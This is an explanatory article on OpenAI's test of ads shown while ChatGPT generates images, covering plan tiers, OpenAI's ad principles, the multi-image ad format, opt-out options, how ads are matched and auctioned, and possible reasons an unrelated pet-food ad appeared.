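# Ads shown while ChatGPT generates images

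## Advertising in ChatGPT before the new format

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the US company OpenAI that responds to typed or spoken requests with text, computer code or pictures. More than 1.2 billion people were using it each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Since February 2026, OpenAI has shown some users ads in a box below ChatGPT's answers.

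On October 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was also testing ads during the wait while ChatGPT generates an image. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes this slot as the processing time between prompts, which is slightly imprecise. An image-generation ad appears after the user submits a prompt and disappears when the image is ready. These ads run on the same plans as the older ads and under the same published promises.

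### The plans, and which of them carry ads

OpenAI offers ChatGPT to individuals in four plans.

| Plan | US price per month | Ads | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Limited and slower |
| Go | $8 | Yes | More images than Free |
| Plus | $20 | No | More complex and accurate images |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No | Unlimited and faster |

The Go price dates from January 2026, when OpenAI launched the plan in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go*); in some other countries OpenAI charges a local price. The $20 Plus price comes from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. Pro cost $200 in January and now has three prices, listed in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The $500 version arrived on September 29, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The image column follows OpenAI's *Pricing* as it stood earlier in 2026, when the Free plan still ran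 on GPT-5.5, so details may have changed.

Free and Go both come with unlimited everyday text chats, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. What the $8 buys is mostly higher limits on other things, such as images, file uploads and data analysis. Someone who makes a lot of pictures but balks at $20 a month is therefore a natural customer for Go, and will see ads there despite paying. (On the same page OpenAI still writes that it "may start testing ads" in Go at some future date, months after it did so. Its help pages do not all keep pace with one another.)

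OpenAI shows no ads, on any plan, to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age users give or on a model that estimates age from signals such as the times of day they are active and the topics they discuss. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the help page for users, also rules out ads near the topics of personal health, mental health and politics, and in Temporary Chats, a mode that neither uses nor updates ChatGPT's memory of the user. Business and school accounts have no ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for tighter limits.

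### How ads came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted the remark in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). It linked his later change of mind about advertising to internal documents, obtained by the news site The Information, in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

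OpenAI publicly announced its plan for ads on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It planned to test them in the US within weeks, on the Free and Go plans only, and said they would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. When the test began, OpenAI added that Free and Go need a lot of infrastructure to stay fast and reliable, and that ads help fund it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider effort to find new kinds of revenue before a possible stock market listing. The two explanations are compatible, and an outsider would struggle to separate them, because ad revenue that helps keep the Free plan running also improves the finances that investors look at.

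The January announcement also contained five principles, which OpenAI has repeated at nearly every later step. The first is mission alignment. OpenAI says it pursues advertising only to support its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits everyone. In practice, this repeats the argument about cheap access. Answer independence means that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that every ad is labeled and kept separate from them. Conversation privacy is a promise to keep users' chats from advertisers and never sell users' data to them.

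The remaining two principles are "choice and control" and "long-term value". Under the first, users can turn off ads personalization and clear the data used for it. Personalization uses past chats, memory and ad history to choose ads. OpenAI also commits to keeping a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them. Under the second, OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

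ChatGPT conversations are private from advertisers, who receive only totals, such as how many times users saw or clicked an ad. But OpenAI's own ad system uses the current conversation to pick an ad, and if personalization is on, it can also use earlier ones.

The promises also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone with a Free account can see whether an ad is labeled. It is harder to check that ads don't influence answers. OpenAI says that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that ChatGPT by default has no access to the ad on the user's screen. This could plausibly keep answers independent, but confirming that they never shift would require access to those systems or a large comparison of answers with and without ads. It is hard to say what would test the promise to rank trust above revenue until the two visibly conflict.

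OpenAI started its US test of ads on February 9, with logged-in adults. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* noted that Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had promised to stay free of ads, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought OpenAI's move was early.

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it excluded them from Temporary Chats, logged-out use and the moment immediately after a user generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. OpenAI still excludes ads from Temporary Chats, but it now has rules for the ads that logged-out users see and describes a test of ads during image generation.

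In a March 26 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced further pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, but it published no figures for either claim. By August 11, ads were also running in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

The bigger change for advertisers came on May 5, when OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced Ads Manager, an online tool in which a business can register, enter its payment details, set a budget, upload ads and follow the results without talking to anyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*, businesses had until then bought ChatGPT ads from OpenAI's sales staff or through a partner such as an advertising agency, and had to spend at least $50,000, a minimum that OpenAI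 then dropped.

By August 31, ads were available in more than 40 countries and tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and that Ads Manager was expanding to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. Ads reached 63 countries in September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and OpenAI added 26 more on October 21. The Information gives the new total as 83, but OpenAI gives it as 89, which is the sum of 63 and 26.

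### The standard ad

The ad most ChatGPT users know is a small unit below a finished answer. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, lists its parts: the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture, and a link to a page on the advertiser's site. A label marks it as sponsored. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user asks for help with a potluck dinner and gets planning tips. A grocer's listing for an enchilada kit appears below the tips, with its price and cooking time.

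Users see one such unit at a time. A menu on the ad lets them hide it, report it, find out why it appeared, or share it with ChatGPT to ask about it. The unit comes after the answer, so users already have what they asked for when it appears and can ignore it by reading no further.

### What advertisers pay for

An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. CPM, or cost per mille, is the price of a thousand impressions. CPC, or cost per click, is the price of one click. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants beyond the click, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a request to be contacted.

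These quantities fit together in a simple way. If an advertiser pays by the impression, each click ends up costing

CPM ÷ (1,000 × click-through rate).

Whether an advertiser pays by the impression or by the click determines who loses money when users ignore an ad. In a hypothetical case with a CPM of $20 and a click-through rate of 0.5%, a thousand impressions cost $20 and bring five clicks, so each click costs $4. (OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.) If the click-through rate halves, an advertiser on CPM still pays $20 per thousand impressions, so its cost per click doubles to $8. If the advertiser instead pays $4 a click, its cost per click stays the same and OpenAI's income from a thousand impressions falls from $20 to $10.

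OpenAI first priced ads only by CPM (cost per thousand impressions) and added CPC (cost per click) in May. OpenAI reported that by the end of August most campaigns used either CPC or bidding aimed at outcomes such as purchases. In one common form of outcome bidding, OpenAI's system looks for users who are likely to convert, but the advertiser still pays for each click, whether or not the user buys anything.

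Conversions such as purchases happen on the advertiser's site, not in ChatGPT, so the advertiser has to report them to OpenAI. It can install a pixel, a small piece of code on its web pages that notifies OpenAI when a visitor buys or signs up. It can also send the same information from its own servers through OpenAI's Conversions API.

### Why making an image takes time

ChatGPT can display a text answer as it writes it, so a user can begin reading long before the end. A user waiting for an image has much less to do. Many image generators begin with random noise and clean it up over a series of steps, each of which runs a large neural network over the whole picture. Others build the picture from a long sequence of small parts, each of which depends on the parts before it. Some systems combine the two methods. With either method, the early stages produce a blur or a fragment, which is seldom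 useful to the user. Each image also ties up expensive chips while the system works on it, so when many people ask at once, some have to wait.

The length of the wait depends partly on the company, which can give some customers more computing power or an earlier place in the queue. In the version of its price list that offered GPT-5.5, OpenAI described image generation as "slower" on Free and "faster" on Pro. By that description, Free users, who can see ads, waited longer for an image than Pro subscribers, who do not see them.

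## What OpenAI's documents say about the format

OpenAI first announced the new ads on October 5, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The post opens with a picture of two phone screens. On each, ChatGPT is partway through making an image while the screen shows product photos from a grocer, Heirloom Grocery, with a "Learn more" button. The post is mostly for businesses. One of its four parts presents the format, and the others cover OpenAI's ad principles, further features and measuring what ads achieve.

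OpenAI argues that the format's pictures help people imagine a product in their own lives. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, the pictures can offer inspiration, show the product in use or show an experience it makes possible. For example, a tent maker could show people cooking beside the tent, or just a lake at dawn. Magazines have carried ads like these for generations, but the standard ChatGPT ad has little room for them because it includes only one small picture.

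As of October 5, OpenAI planned to start testing the format in the United States later that month, with a first group of advertisers. According to the same summary, the ads would "initially" run during image generation, so they could later appear elsewhere. OpenAI promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the image being generated.

In its post about the first ads test, OpenAI wrote that it would add more ad formats over time. In June, the card below an answer was still the only format, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). By October 23, OpenAI's help page for users described its test of ads during image generation as current. On November 10, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* that the format seemed to be live.

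### On the user's screen

The fullest description of the format is on that help page, in an answer of a few sentences. OpenAI gives this order of events:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for an image.
2. While ChatGPT generates it, the user may see an ad with several pictures, all from one advertiser. The ad carries a label and is separate from the image the user asked for.
3. The user can select the ad, which opens the advertiser's link.
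4. When the image is finished, the ad disappears.

The word "may" in the second step means that some images will come without an ad. The fourth step matters most to users because it ends the ad when the image is ready. Many video sites make viewers watch a whole ad, or enough of it for a "skip" button to appear. If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, nobody will have to finish an ad before seeing a completed image. However, OpenAI sets no maximum time for the ad and does not promise that images will arrive as quickly with ads as without them.

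One early report had the order wrong. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI launches visual ads that appear alongside image generation results* (2026) placed the ad after the finished image, and reasoned that this would catch users at a moment of high engagement without interrupting the generation process. In fact the ad comes first and goes away when the result arrives. (The same report called the format OpenAI's first known venture into advertising, nearly eight months after the first ads in ChatGPT.)

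The ad's disappearance could annoy users who are interested in it. Someone comparing six pictures of garden chairs, for example, may lose them before finishing. OpenAI offers a partial remedy in ChatGPT's ad settings, a history of ads the user has viewed or interacted with, where the ad should still appear. Access to this history depends on region and eligibility.

The label matters more here than it does below a text answer. Few people would mistake a product card for part of a paragraph about potluck dinners, but a user who has asked for a picture could briefly mistake the pictures in an ad for drafts. The "Learn more" button makes this less likely, as does the presence of several pictures when the user probably expected one.

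"Separate" could refer to layout, meaning that the ad occupies its own part of the screen. It could also refer to content: if someone asks for a picture of a kitchen and sees a refrigerator maker's ad during the wait, that maker's refrigerator should not appear in the picture. OpenAI promises in general that advertisers cannot shape or alter ChatGPT's responses, which would naturally include generated images. On the same page, however, OpenAI mentions "ChatGPT's response" and "the image being created" as if they were two things. It probably intends no distinction, but a promise that named images would make clear that they are covered.

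### What an advertiser supplies

OpenAI's documents do not always distinguish the type of ad from the place where it runs. A multi-image ad is a type of ad that a business can create in Ads Manager. An image-generation ad is any ad shown while a user waits for an image.

OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, a guide for advertisers, gives the specifications for multi-image ads. OpenAI released the format in Ads Manager on Monday, October 26, as an open beta, an early version that advertisers can use before OpenAI considers it finished. When creating an ad, a business now chooses between a single image and multiple images. A multi-image ad needs four to six square pictures, and its headline and description follow the same rules as in a single-image ad. The ad has one web address, which opens when someone clicks any of the pictures. The only button available is "Learn more".

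Because the ad links to a single address, a shop that shows six different shoes cannot send each shopper to the shoe they tapped. OpenAI advises advertisers to link to a relevant product page, collection or article rather than a generic homepage. The shoe shop would have to link to a collection page, where the shopper has to find the shoe again. The format suits one product shown from several angles, or several scenes on one theme, better than an assortment of products.

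Businesses often add short tags, known as UTM tags, to the links in their ads to track which ad each visitor came from. Because the pictures in a multi-image ad share one address, these tags can identify the ad but not the picture. To find out whether the lake at dawn does better than the people cooking, an advertiser would need to run them in separate ads and compare the results.

Otherwise, the multi-image ad is an ordinary ChatGPT ad. Businesses can use it in standard campaigns that aim for reach (showing the ad to many people), clicks or conversions. OpenAI asks for simple pictures that match the text, and it can reject ads that are misleading or otherwise break its policies. The advertiser's page must also allow visits from OpenAI's bots.

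OpenAI does not offer to make the images for these ads. Ads Manager can suggest a draft ad by copying an image, title and description from the advertiser's website, and OpenAI says this feature does not use AI to create new text or images.

The guide has no information about where multi-image ads run, and it lists no setting for requesting or refusing the image-generation slot. OpenAI writes on its help page for users that the ad below an answer may contain one or several images. A business that uploads six photos may therefore find them below text answers, in the wait for an image, or in both places. A user who sees four pictures of lamps under a text answer about lighting is probably seeing a multi-image ad in the older position. OpenAI's introductory guide for advertisers still describes only ads below responses.

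OpenAI meant the October test for a first group of advertisers, but the open beta reached far more businesses. The two launch plans also leave it unclear whether any business in the beta can run ads during image generation or only the first group still can. Either way, the number of businesses that make multi-image ads would be a poor guide to how many ads appear while people wait.

### Who can see the ads, and where OpenAI keeps them out

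OpenAI has published no separate eligibility rules for ads during image generation, so its general rules apply, and adults on the Free and Go plans can see these ads. OpenAI requires ads for logged-out users to suit all audiences, presumably because it has no account from which to judge their age. It shows ads with mature content only to eligible logged-in users.

OpenAI announced a US test of the format and gave no dates for other countries. A day later, Kitson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature* that the ads were already active for Free and Go users in 31 European countries. That cannot be right, because the US test was to be the first and had not yet started. Kitson was most likely describing the standard ads below answers, since OpenAI's rules on personalization group together the same 31 countries, which are the 30 members of the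 European Economic Area and Switzerland.

If OpenAI brings the format to those 31 countries, ChatGPT may choose ads there using only the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language, because OpenAI does not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of certain conversations. Its October announcement added emotionally vulnerable contexts to the help page's examples of health and politics. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI uses "placement guardrails" to determine whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, and these should keep ads out of such contexts.

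These rules are harder to apply to images than to text. ChatGPT can place an ad below a text answer after writing it, so the system could in principle check both the question and the answer. An ad shown during image generation has to appear before the picture is finished, so the system can check only the request and the earlier conversation. A request for a campaign poster is clearly political and should bring no ad. But if someone uploads a photo of a parent who has just died and types "make this look like an oil painting", there is no sign of grief in the wording. The guardrails would have to detect it from earlier messages, if there are any.

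OpenAI has separate rules for which conversations can show ads and which advertisers it accepts. It currently accepts no political ads anywhere in ChatGPT, but it accepts some health and finance advertisers if they meet what it calls strict criteria. An insurer's ad could therefore appear while someone makes a birthday card, though it should not appear in a chat about a diagnosis.

OpenAI now lets some advertisers use Negative Phrases, a tool for businesses with narrow requirements about where their ads appear. It is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which check for advertisers whether ads run in suitable places. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, Lidiane Jones, who heads Integral Ad Science, said that its evaluation would test OpenAI's safeguards across a range of scenarios while preserving the privacy of real conversations. This could be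 the first outside check on the safeguards, which otherwise depend on OpenAI's own assurances. However, the evaluation is meant to reassure advertisers, and the content that embarrasses brands only partly overlaps with what upsets users.

### The earlier rule on images

Two other sources support TechInformed's report that OpenAI at first kept ads away from finished images. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI's public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*, OpenAI's help page at the time ruled out ads "after image generation", in Temporary Chats, for logged-out users, and in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. OpenAI said it would share updates if this changed. *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* lists the same four exclusions, but words the first as "image generation results". These are second-hand accounts of a page that OpenAI has since rewritten.

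The old rule against ads after images kept image generation entirely free of ads, because at the time ChatGPT could show ads only below answers. Users had no reason to think the wait for an image was treated differently. Read literally, the rule covered only the space below a finished image, so an ad that disappears before the image is ready would not have broken it, but that reading is a bit too legalistic.

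OpenAI kept only one of the four exclusions, the one for Temporary Chats, in the October version of the help page. It no longer makes an exception for finished images and writes only that ads may appear below a ChatGPT response. Under that wording, OpenAI could show a user one ad during the wait and another below the finished image. The rule of one ad unit at a time would not prevent this, since the first ad would be gone before the second appeared. OpenAI does not describe showing two ads this way and may not plan to.

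We can only guess why OpenAI left images out at first. One possible reason is that generated pictures are unpredictable, and a company might not want its logo directly below a strange or ugly one. If so, the new format avoids the problem because the ad disappears when the image is ready.

OpenAI announced the change publicly, so it can fairly claim to have shared an update. The change also didn't break any of the five principles, because OpenAI had not promised in any of them to keep ads away from images. The exclusion was a help-page rule for a test, and OpenAI could drop it without changing the principles. The same is true of the rule that still keeps ads out of Temporary Chats.

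### Making images without ads

Several options in ChatGPT's settings appear to let Free users in the United States keep making images without seeing ads while they wait.

Turning off ads personalization changes how ChatGPT selects ads but does not stop them from appearing. Users can also hide an ad through its menu, but other ads can still appear in its place.

The Ads-Free option is free and removes every ad, but it also lowers the user's message limits and removes some tools. OpenAI's examples are image generation and deep research (a tool that searches many sources and writes a long report), so the option does not provide ad-free image generation. To turn it on, the user opens the ad controls in ChatGPT's settings, selects "Change plan to go ad-free", then "Reduce message limits", and confirms.

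OpenAI could be clearer about how the ad-free option affects access to images. On its help page, it says in one place that the option comes with no access to tools like images, and in another that such tools "may" be unavailable. The button and OpenAI's description of the prompt that explains the trade-off mention only message limits, so someone could easily complete all the steps before finding out about images. The user can easily undo the choice in the settings. ChatGPT may also show a banner offering a paid upgrade or the return of ads when the user hits a limit.

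A user could also turn Ads-Free on for text and off whenever they want an image. OpenAI describes no limit on switching. The user would see fewer ads overall, but would still see the ones shown during image generation.

Paying for Go does not remove the ads either. Go subscribers can generate more images, and an ad may appear with each one. They cannot use the Ads-Free option. OpenAI tells those who want it to return to the Free plan, where they would lose image generation, or to upgrade.

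Plus is therefore the cheapest plan on which OpenAI promises both image generation and no ads. It costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is $144 more than the $96 a Go subscriber pays each year.

Temporary Chats carry no ads on any plan, so a Free user may be able to avoid ads by generating images in one, if ChatGPT allows that. ChatGPT could not use its memory of the user in that chat. OpenAI does not list Temporary Chats among the ways to avoid ads.

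Under the relevant principle, "choice and control", OpenAI promises to keep ways to avoid ads, and it now counts a free option "with additional limits" among them. OpenAI has kept that promise as written, because it never said that people could avoid ads and keep everything else.

Under the early rules, a Free user could accept ads below text answers and still make images without ads around them. Now the same user has to accept ads in both places, give up images or pay for Plus. The free way to avoid ads is now of little use to someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to make images, because it means giving them up.

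OpenAI replies that the ads pay for access. In August, it wrote that the ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week, and it described ads as one part of a business that also sells subscriptions, services for companies and metered use of its models. On this view, the Ads-Free option has limits because of cost, not as a punishment. A user who pays nothing and sees no ads brings in no money, but every image still takes up expensive chips. If OpenAI has to economize on such users, images are a sensible place to start.

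This argument is reasonable, and it would be odd to insist that OpenAI owes anyone unlimited free images without ads. But it doesn't explain why the free option has to be all or nothing. OpenAI could, for instance, allow a few ad-free images a week. The expense would depend on what an image costs to make and what an ad during the wait brings in, and OpenAI gives neither figure in its case for ads.

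The argument is weaker for Go, whose subscribers pay and still see the ads. OpenAI might answer that $8 doesn't cover the cost of serving a heavy user of images and that the price would have to rise without ads, which may well be true. When OpenAI brought Go to the United States, it listed expanded image creation among the things the $8 would buy, and it announced in the same post that Go would carry ads. At that point, it had not yet started showing ads while users waited for images.

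## How an ad is chosen and what the first users saw

On November 10, 2026, Juozas Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot on X of a pet-food ad that ChatGPT showed him while making an image. He wrote that he had started seeing these ads that day and that his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food". He tagged Barry Schwartz, who edits the search-marketing news site Search Engine Roundtable. Schwartz also got an ad while generating an image, and published a screenshot and a short video. According to Schwartz, the ad appears under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappears once the image is ready, as OpenAI had said it would.

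The ads may have begun before November 10, the day somebody noticed them. OpenAI's help page already described the test as current by October 23, so some users could have seen these ads for two weeks or more before anyone posted about them.

Schwartz lives in the New York area, which fits OpenAI's plan to start in the United States. Seyfferth (2026) reported on the ads the same day in *ChatGPT blendet Anzeigen während der Bildgenerierung ein*, on the German site Dr. Web, and left open whether they would come to Germany.

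### How much a few screenshots can show

The posts show that the format is live, how OpenAI words it, and that at least one user, Kaziukėnas, got an ad that seemed to him unrelated to his chat. His description is the only evidence of the mismatch, since nobody else can read the whole conversation. Schwartz did not say whether his ad suited his request.

Users' screenshots are a poor guide to how often ads are unrelated to the chat, because people rarely post a screenshot of an ad that makes sense. Suppose ChatGPT showed a million of these ads on November 10. Even if only 1% were unrelated, that would be 10,000 ads, easily enough to produce one puzzled post. One such post would therefore be unsurprising whether the rate was 1% or 60%.

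Schwartz's success in reproducing what Kaziukėnas saw is weak evidence that OpenAI was showing the ads to more than a tiny share of accounts. If only one account in a hundred could get them, he would probably have failed. But other people may have tried, failed and posted nothing, and both men follow ChatGPT's ads far more closely than most users do. Kaziukėnas had spotted other new advertising features before OpenAI released them.

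Complaints about irrelevant ads predate this format. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described the same problem with standard ads. People clicked on those ads at a reasonable rate, but problems arose after the click. People sometimes click out of curiosity, so a system that judged relevance mainly by clicks could keep rating poor matches as good ones.

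### Finding ads that might fit

OpenAI's system first looks for ads that might suit the conversation and then holds an auction among them.

Advertisers help with the search by writing context hints, which describe conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. A company that sells hiking boots might write "planning a long hike" or "blisters". The hints apply to an ad group, a set of ads that share a maximum bid. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but do not guarantee that an ad will run in any particular conversation. On a search engine, by contrast, a business can buy an exact phrase and compete whenever somebody types it. OpenAI's system also considers the ad's title, its text and the page it links to.

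For information about the user, the system relies mainly on the current chat. If ads personalization is on, it also uses the user's earlier chats and interactions with ads, such as which ones the user hid. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* adds that the use of this additional information depends on the country as well as the user's settings.

OpenAI published a post about the machinery on October 21, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which appears on OpenAI's *Engineering* page. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the steps:

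1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
2. It uses an index to find ads whose embeddings lie close to those of the conversation.
3. A language model, trained further for this job, interprets the chat and nominates candidates.

Embeddings let the system match on meaning rather than shared words. A chat about sore heels after a long walk can lead to an ad for boots even if the user never types "boots". The index is approximate, so it finds close matches quickly without comparing the chat with every ad, but it can occasionally miss a good one.

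According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the language model can take several messages into account when choosing an ad. This should help with image requests. For example, someone who mentions a trip to Norway, asks about tents, and then requests a picture of a campsite by a fjord is a likely buyer of camping gear, though the picture request alone could have come from a painter.

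Still, image requests probably give the system less information about what a user might buy than questions do. Someone who asks which stroller folds smallest is probably shopping for one, but there is no obvious product to advertise to someone who asks for a castle on the moon. Many image requests are also corrections to an earlier picture, such as "make it bluer", which contain almost no information about what to advertise. The system also has to choose the ad before there is a picture to go by.

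EconoTimes also reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, so a slow or broken ad service does not delay a response. If OpenAI built image generation the same way, a slow ad search should not delay an image either.

### The auction

When several ads are eligible, OpenAI ranks them by a combination of factors that includes relevance and the advertisers' bids. It calls the method a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. OpenAI has not published its exact formula, but the standard form of such an auction is simple:

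score = bid × relevance

The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays only the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's score.

If advertiser A bids $5 per click for an ad with a relevance of 0.4, and advertiser B bids $3 for an ad with a relevance of 0.9, A's score is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and B's is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. B wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9 = $2.22 per click. To overtake B, A would have to bid more than 2.7 ÷ 0.4 = $6.75, which is more than twice B's bid.

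The second-price rule gives advertisers little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $3 to B and it bids $2.50 instead, its score drops to 2.25, which still beats A, and it still pays $2.22. If it bids $2, its score drops to 1.8 and it loses a click that would have cost it $2.22. In this example, a lower bid can lose B the slot but never reduces the price it pays.

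OpenAI's real calculation must be more complicated. Some advertisers bid for clicks and others for impressions, so the system needs a way to compare the two. One common way is to multiply a click bid by the expected click-through rate, which turns it into a bid per impression. OpenAI says it selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to maximize value for both advertisers and users. It has not published how much weight each side gets.

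Advertisers set their maximum bids in advance, and Ads Manager may show them whether a bid is likely to be competitive. Until this year, advertisers who pay by the impression had a fixed maximum. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI now let each of them choose its own. OpenAI was also starting a small test of placements that contain ads from several advertisers, which also use second-price auctions. An image-generation ad contains several pictures, but all from one advertiser, so the runner-up's ad isn't shown.

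Much of the web sells ads through real-time bidding. While a page loads, an exchange sends information about the page and the visitor to many potential buyers, and each buyer's software decides what to bid. ChatGPT does not use real-time bidding, Benji Shomair, a vice president at OpenAI, told Debra Aho Williamson in an interview for The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026). Outside companies supply budgets, bids and ads, and OpenAI alone decides which ad to show.

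In the same interview, Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, gave privacy as a reason. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, so it has to do the matching itself. This protects users, but only OpenAI can see why an ad was chosen, so the advertiser may be as puzzled as the user when a strange ad appears.

### Possible explanations for the pet-food ad

There are at least three plausible hypotheses for why Kaziukėnas got an ad for pet food, and more than one could be true.

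To try them out, add a pet-food maker to the example. It bids $4 for a click, and the relevance of its ad to a chat about something else is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.4. Against A and B it has no chance. It would have to bid more than $27 to beat B, and OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with $3 to $5. An extravagant bid is therefore an unlikely explanation by itself. Something else has to change:

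| Situation | Relevance of the pet-food ad | Its score | Best rival score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 | B wins |
| No rivals, no minimum relevance | 0.1 | 0.4 | None | Pet food wins |
| No rivals, minimum relevance of 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | None | No ad |
| A and B compete, user once chatted about a dog | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | Pet food wins |

Very few advertisers may have been competing for the slot. OpenAI describes the format as multi-image, so advertisers with only single-image ads may not be able to enter, and most businesses had been able to make multi-image ads for just 15 days when Kaziukėnas posted his screenshot. If A and B were absent, the pet-food maker would win with a score of 0.4. It would also pay very little, because with no runner-up to set the price, it would owe only any minimum OpenAI may charge.

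OpenAI had ad space to spare around this time and may have had trouble filling it. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* cites three people familiar with deals to bring in more ads through two companies whose software advertisers already use. An OpenAI spokesperson instead said the purpose was to fit into advertisers' existing ways of working, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). Neither report is specifically about image generation.

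**A low relevance threshold.** A shortage of competing advertisers explains why pet food ranked first, but not why OpenAI showed it at all. The system could have left the space empty, as in the third row of the table, so OpenAI must either set no minimum relevance for this slot or set one low enough for pet food to pass. The unused space reported by The Information suggests that the system sometimes shows nothing, though it could also mean that OpenAI had no eligible ad to show.

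A company testing a new format has a reason to be lenient about when it shows an ad, because it can't learn how users react to ads it doesn't show. OpenAI also has a reason to be strict, because it promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue. MediaPost's August report makes leniency somewhat more plausible, because standard ads were also appearing where they didn't fit, even though they had been open to many advertisers for months.

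**Information from outside the chat.** Kaziukėnas wrote that his conversation had nothing to do with dogs. He did not say whether he has a dog or had ever asked ChatGPT about one. If he had asked, and ads personalization was on, the ad may have suited him even though it was unrelated to that conversation. In the table, an earlier chat about a dog raises the pet-food ad's relevance to 0.8. The ad then beats B in a full auction, and its advertiser pays 2.7 ÷ 0.8 = $3.38 for a click.

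According to Digital Applied, advertisers can also upload data about their customers and aim ads at them using Audience Tools, for which OpenAI introduced terms in June. A pet-food company could use such a tool to reach past customers, whatever they were talking to ChatGPT about.

Users can investigate this explanation more easily than the other two. They can open "About this ad" in the ad's menu, though during image generation they have to do so before the picture is finished. The ad settings may also list the topics that ChatGPT uses to choose ads. A better test would be to send the same image requests from an account with personalization on and from a new account with no history. If the new account also got pet food ads, earlier chats could not be the cause. A similar comparison may eventually be possible in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where OpenAI does not initially personalize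 ads. If the format arrives there and the ads are just as odd, that would also rule out earlier chats.

For now, the most likely explanation seems to be a combination of few advertisers and a lenient threshold, mostly because the format was so new. If so, the ads should become more relevant as more businesses make multi-image ads, even if OpenAI changes nothing. But a single dog-related chat in Kaziukėnas's history would overturn this explanation.

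### What advertisers learn about the user

The pet-food company did not learn what Kaziukėnas was talking about. In Ads Manager, advertisers see aggregate figures for impressions, clicks, spending, click-through rate, average prices and conversions. OpenAI says on its help page for users that advertisers never receive their chats, chat history, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device's internet connection).

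This protection covers what OpenAI sends, but not what happens after a click, when the user's browser opens the advertiser's website. Every website receives its visitors' IP addresses, and many set cookies to recognize them later. If the visitor buys something, the shop also gets a name, an address and a payment. The shop can use tracking tags in the link to see that this customer came from a particular ChatGPT ad.

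The shop can then guess what a visitor was discussing with ChatGPT. If it runs one ad group with hints about puppies and another with hints about elderly dogs with bad joints, and tags the links differently, a visitor from the second group has probably been discussing an elderly dog. Hints only guide the matching, so the guess can be far off, as the pet-food ad illustrates. A click on an ad shown during image generation should reveal even less, because the requested picture may be unrelated to the product.

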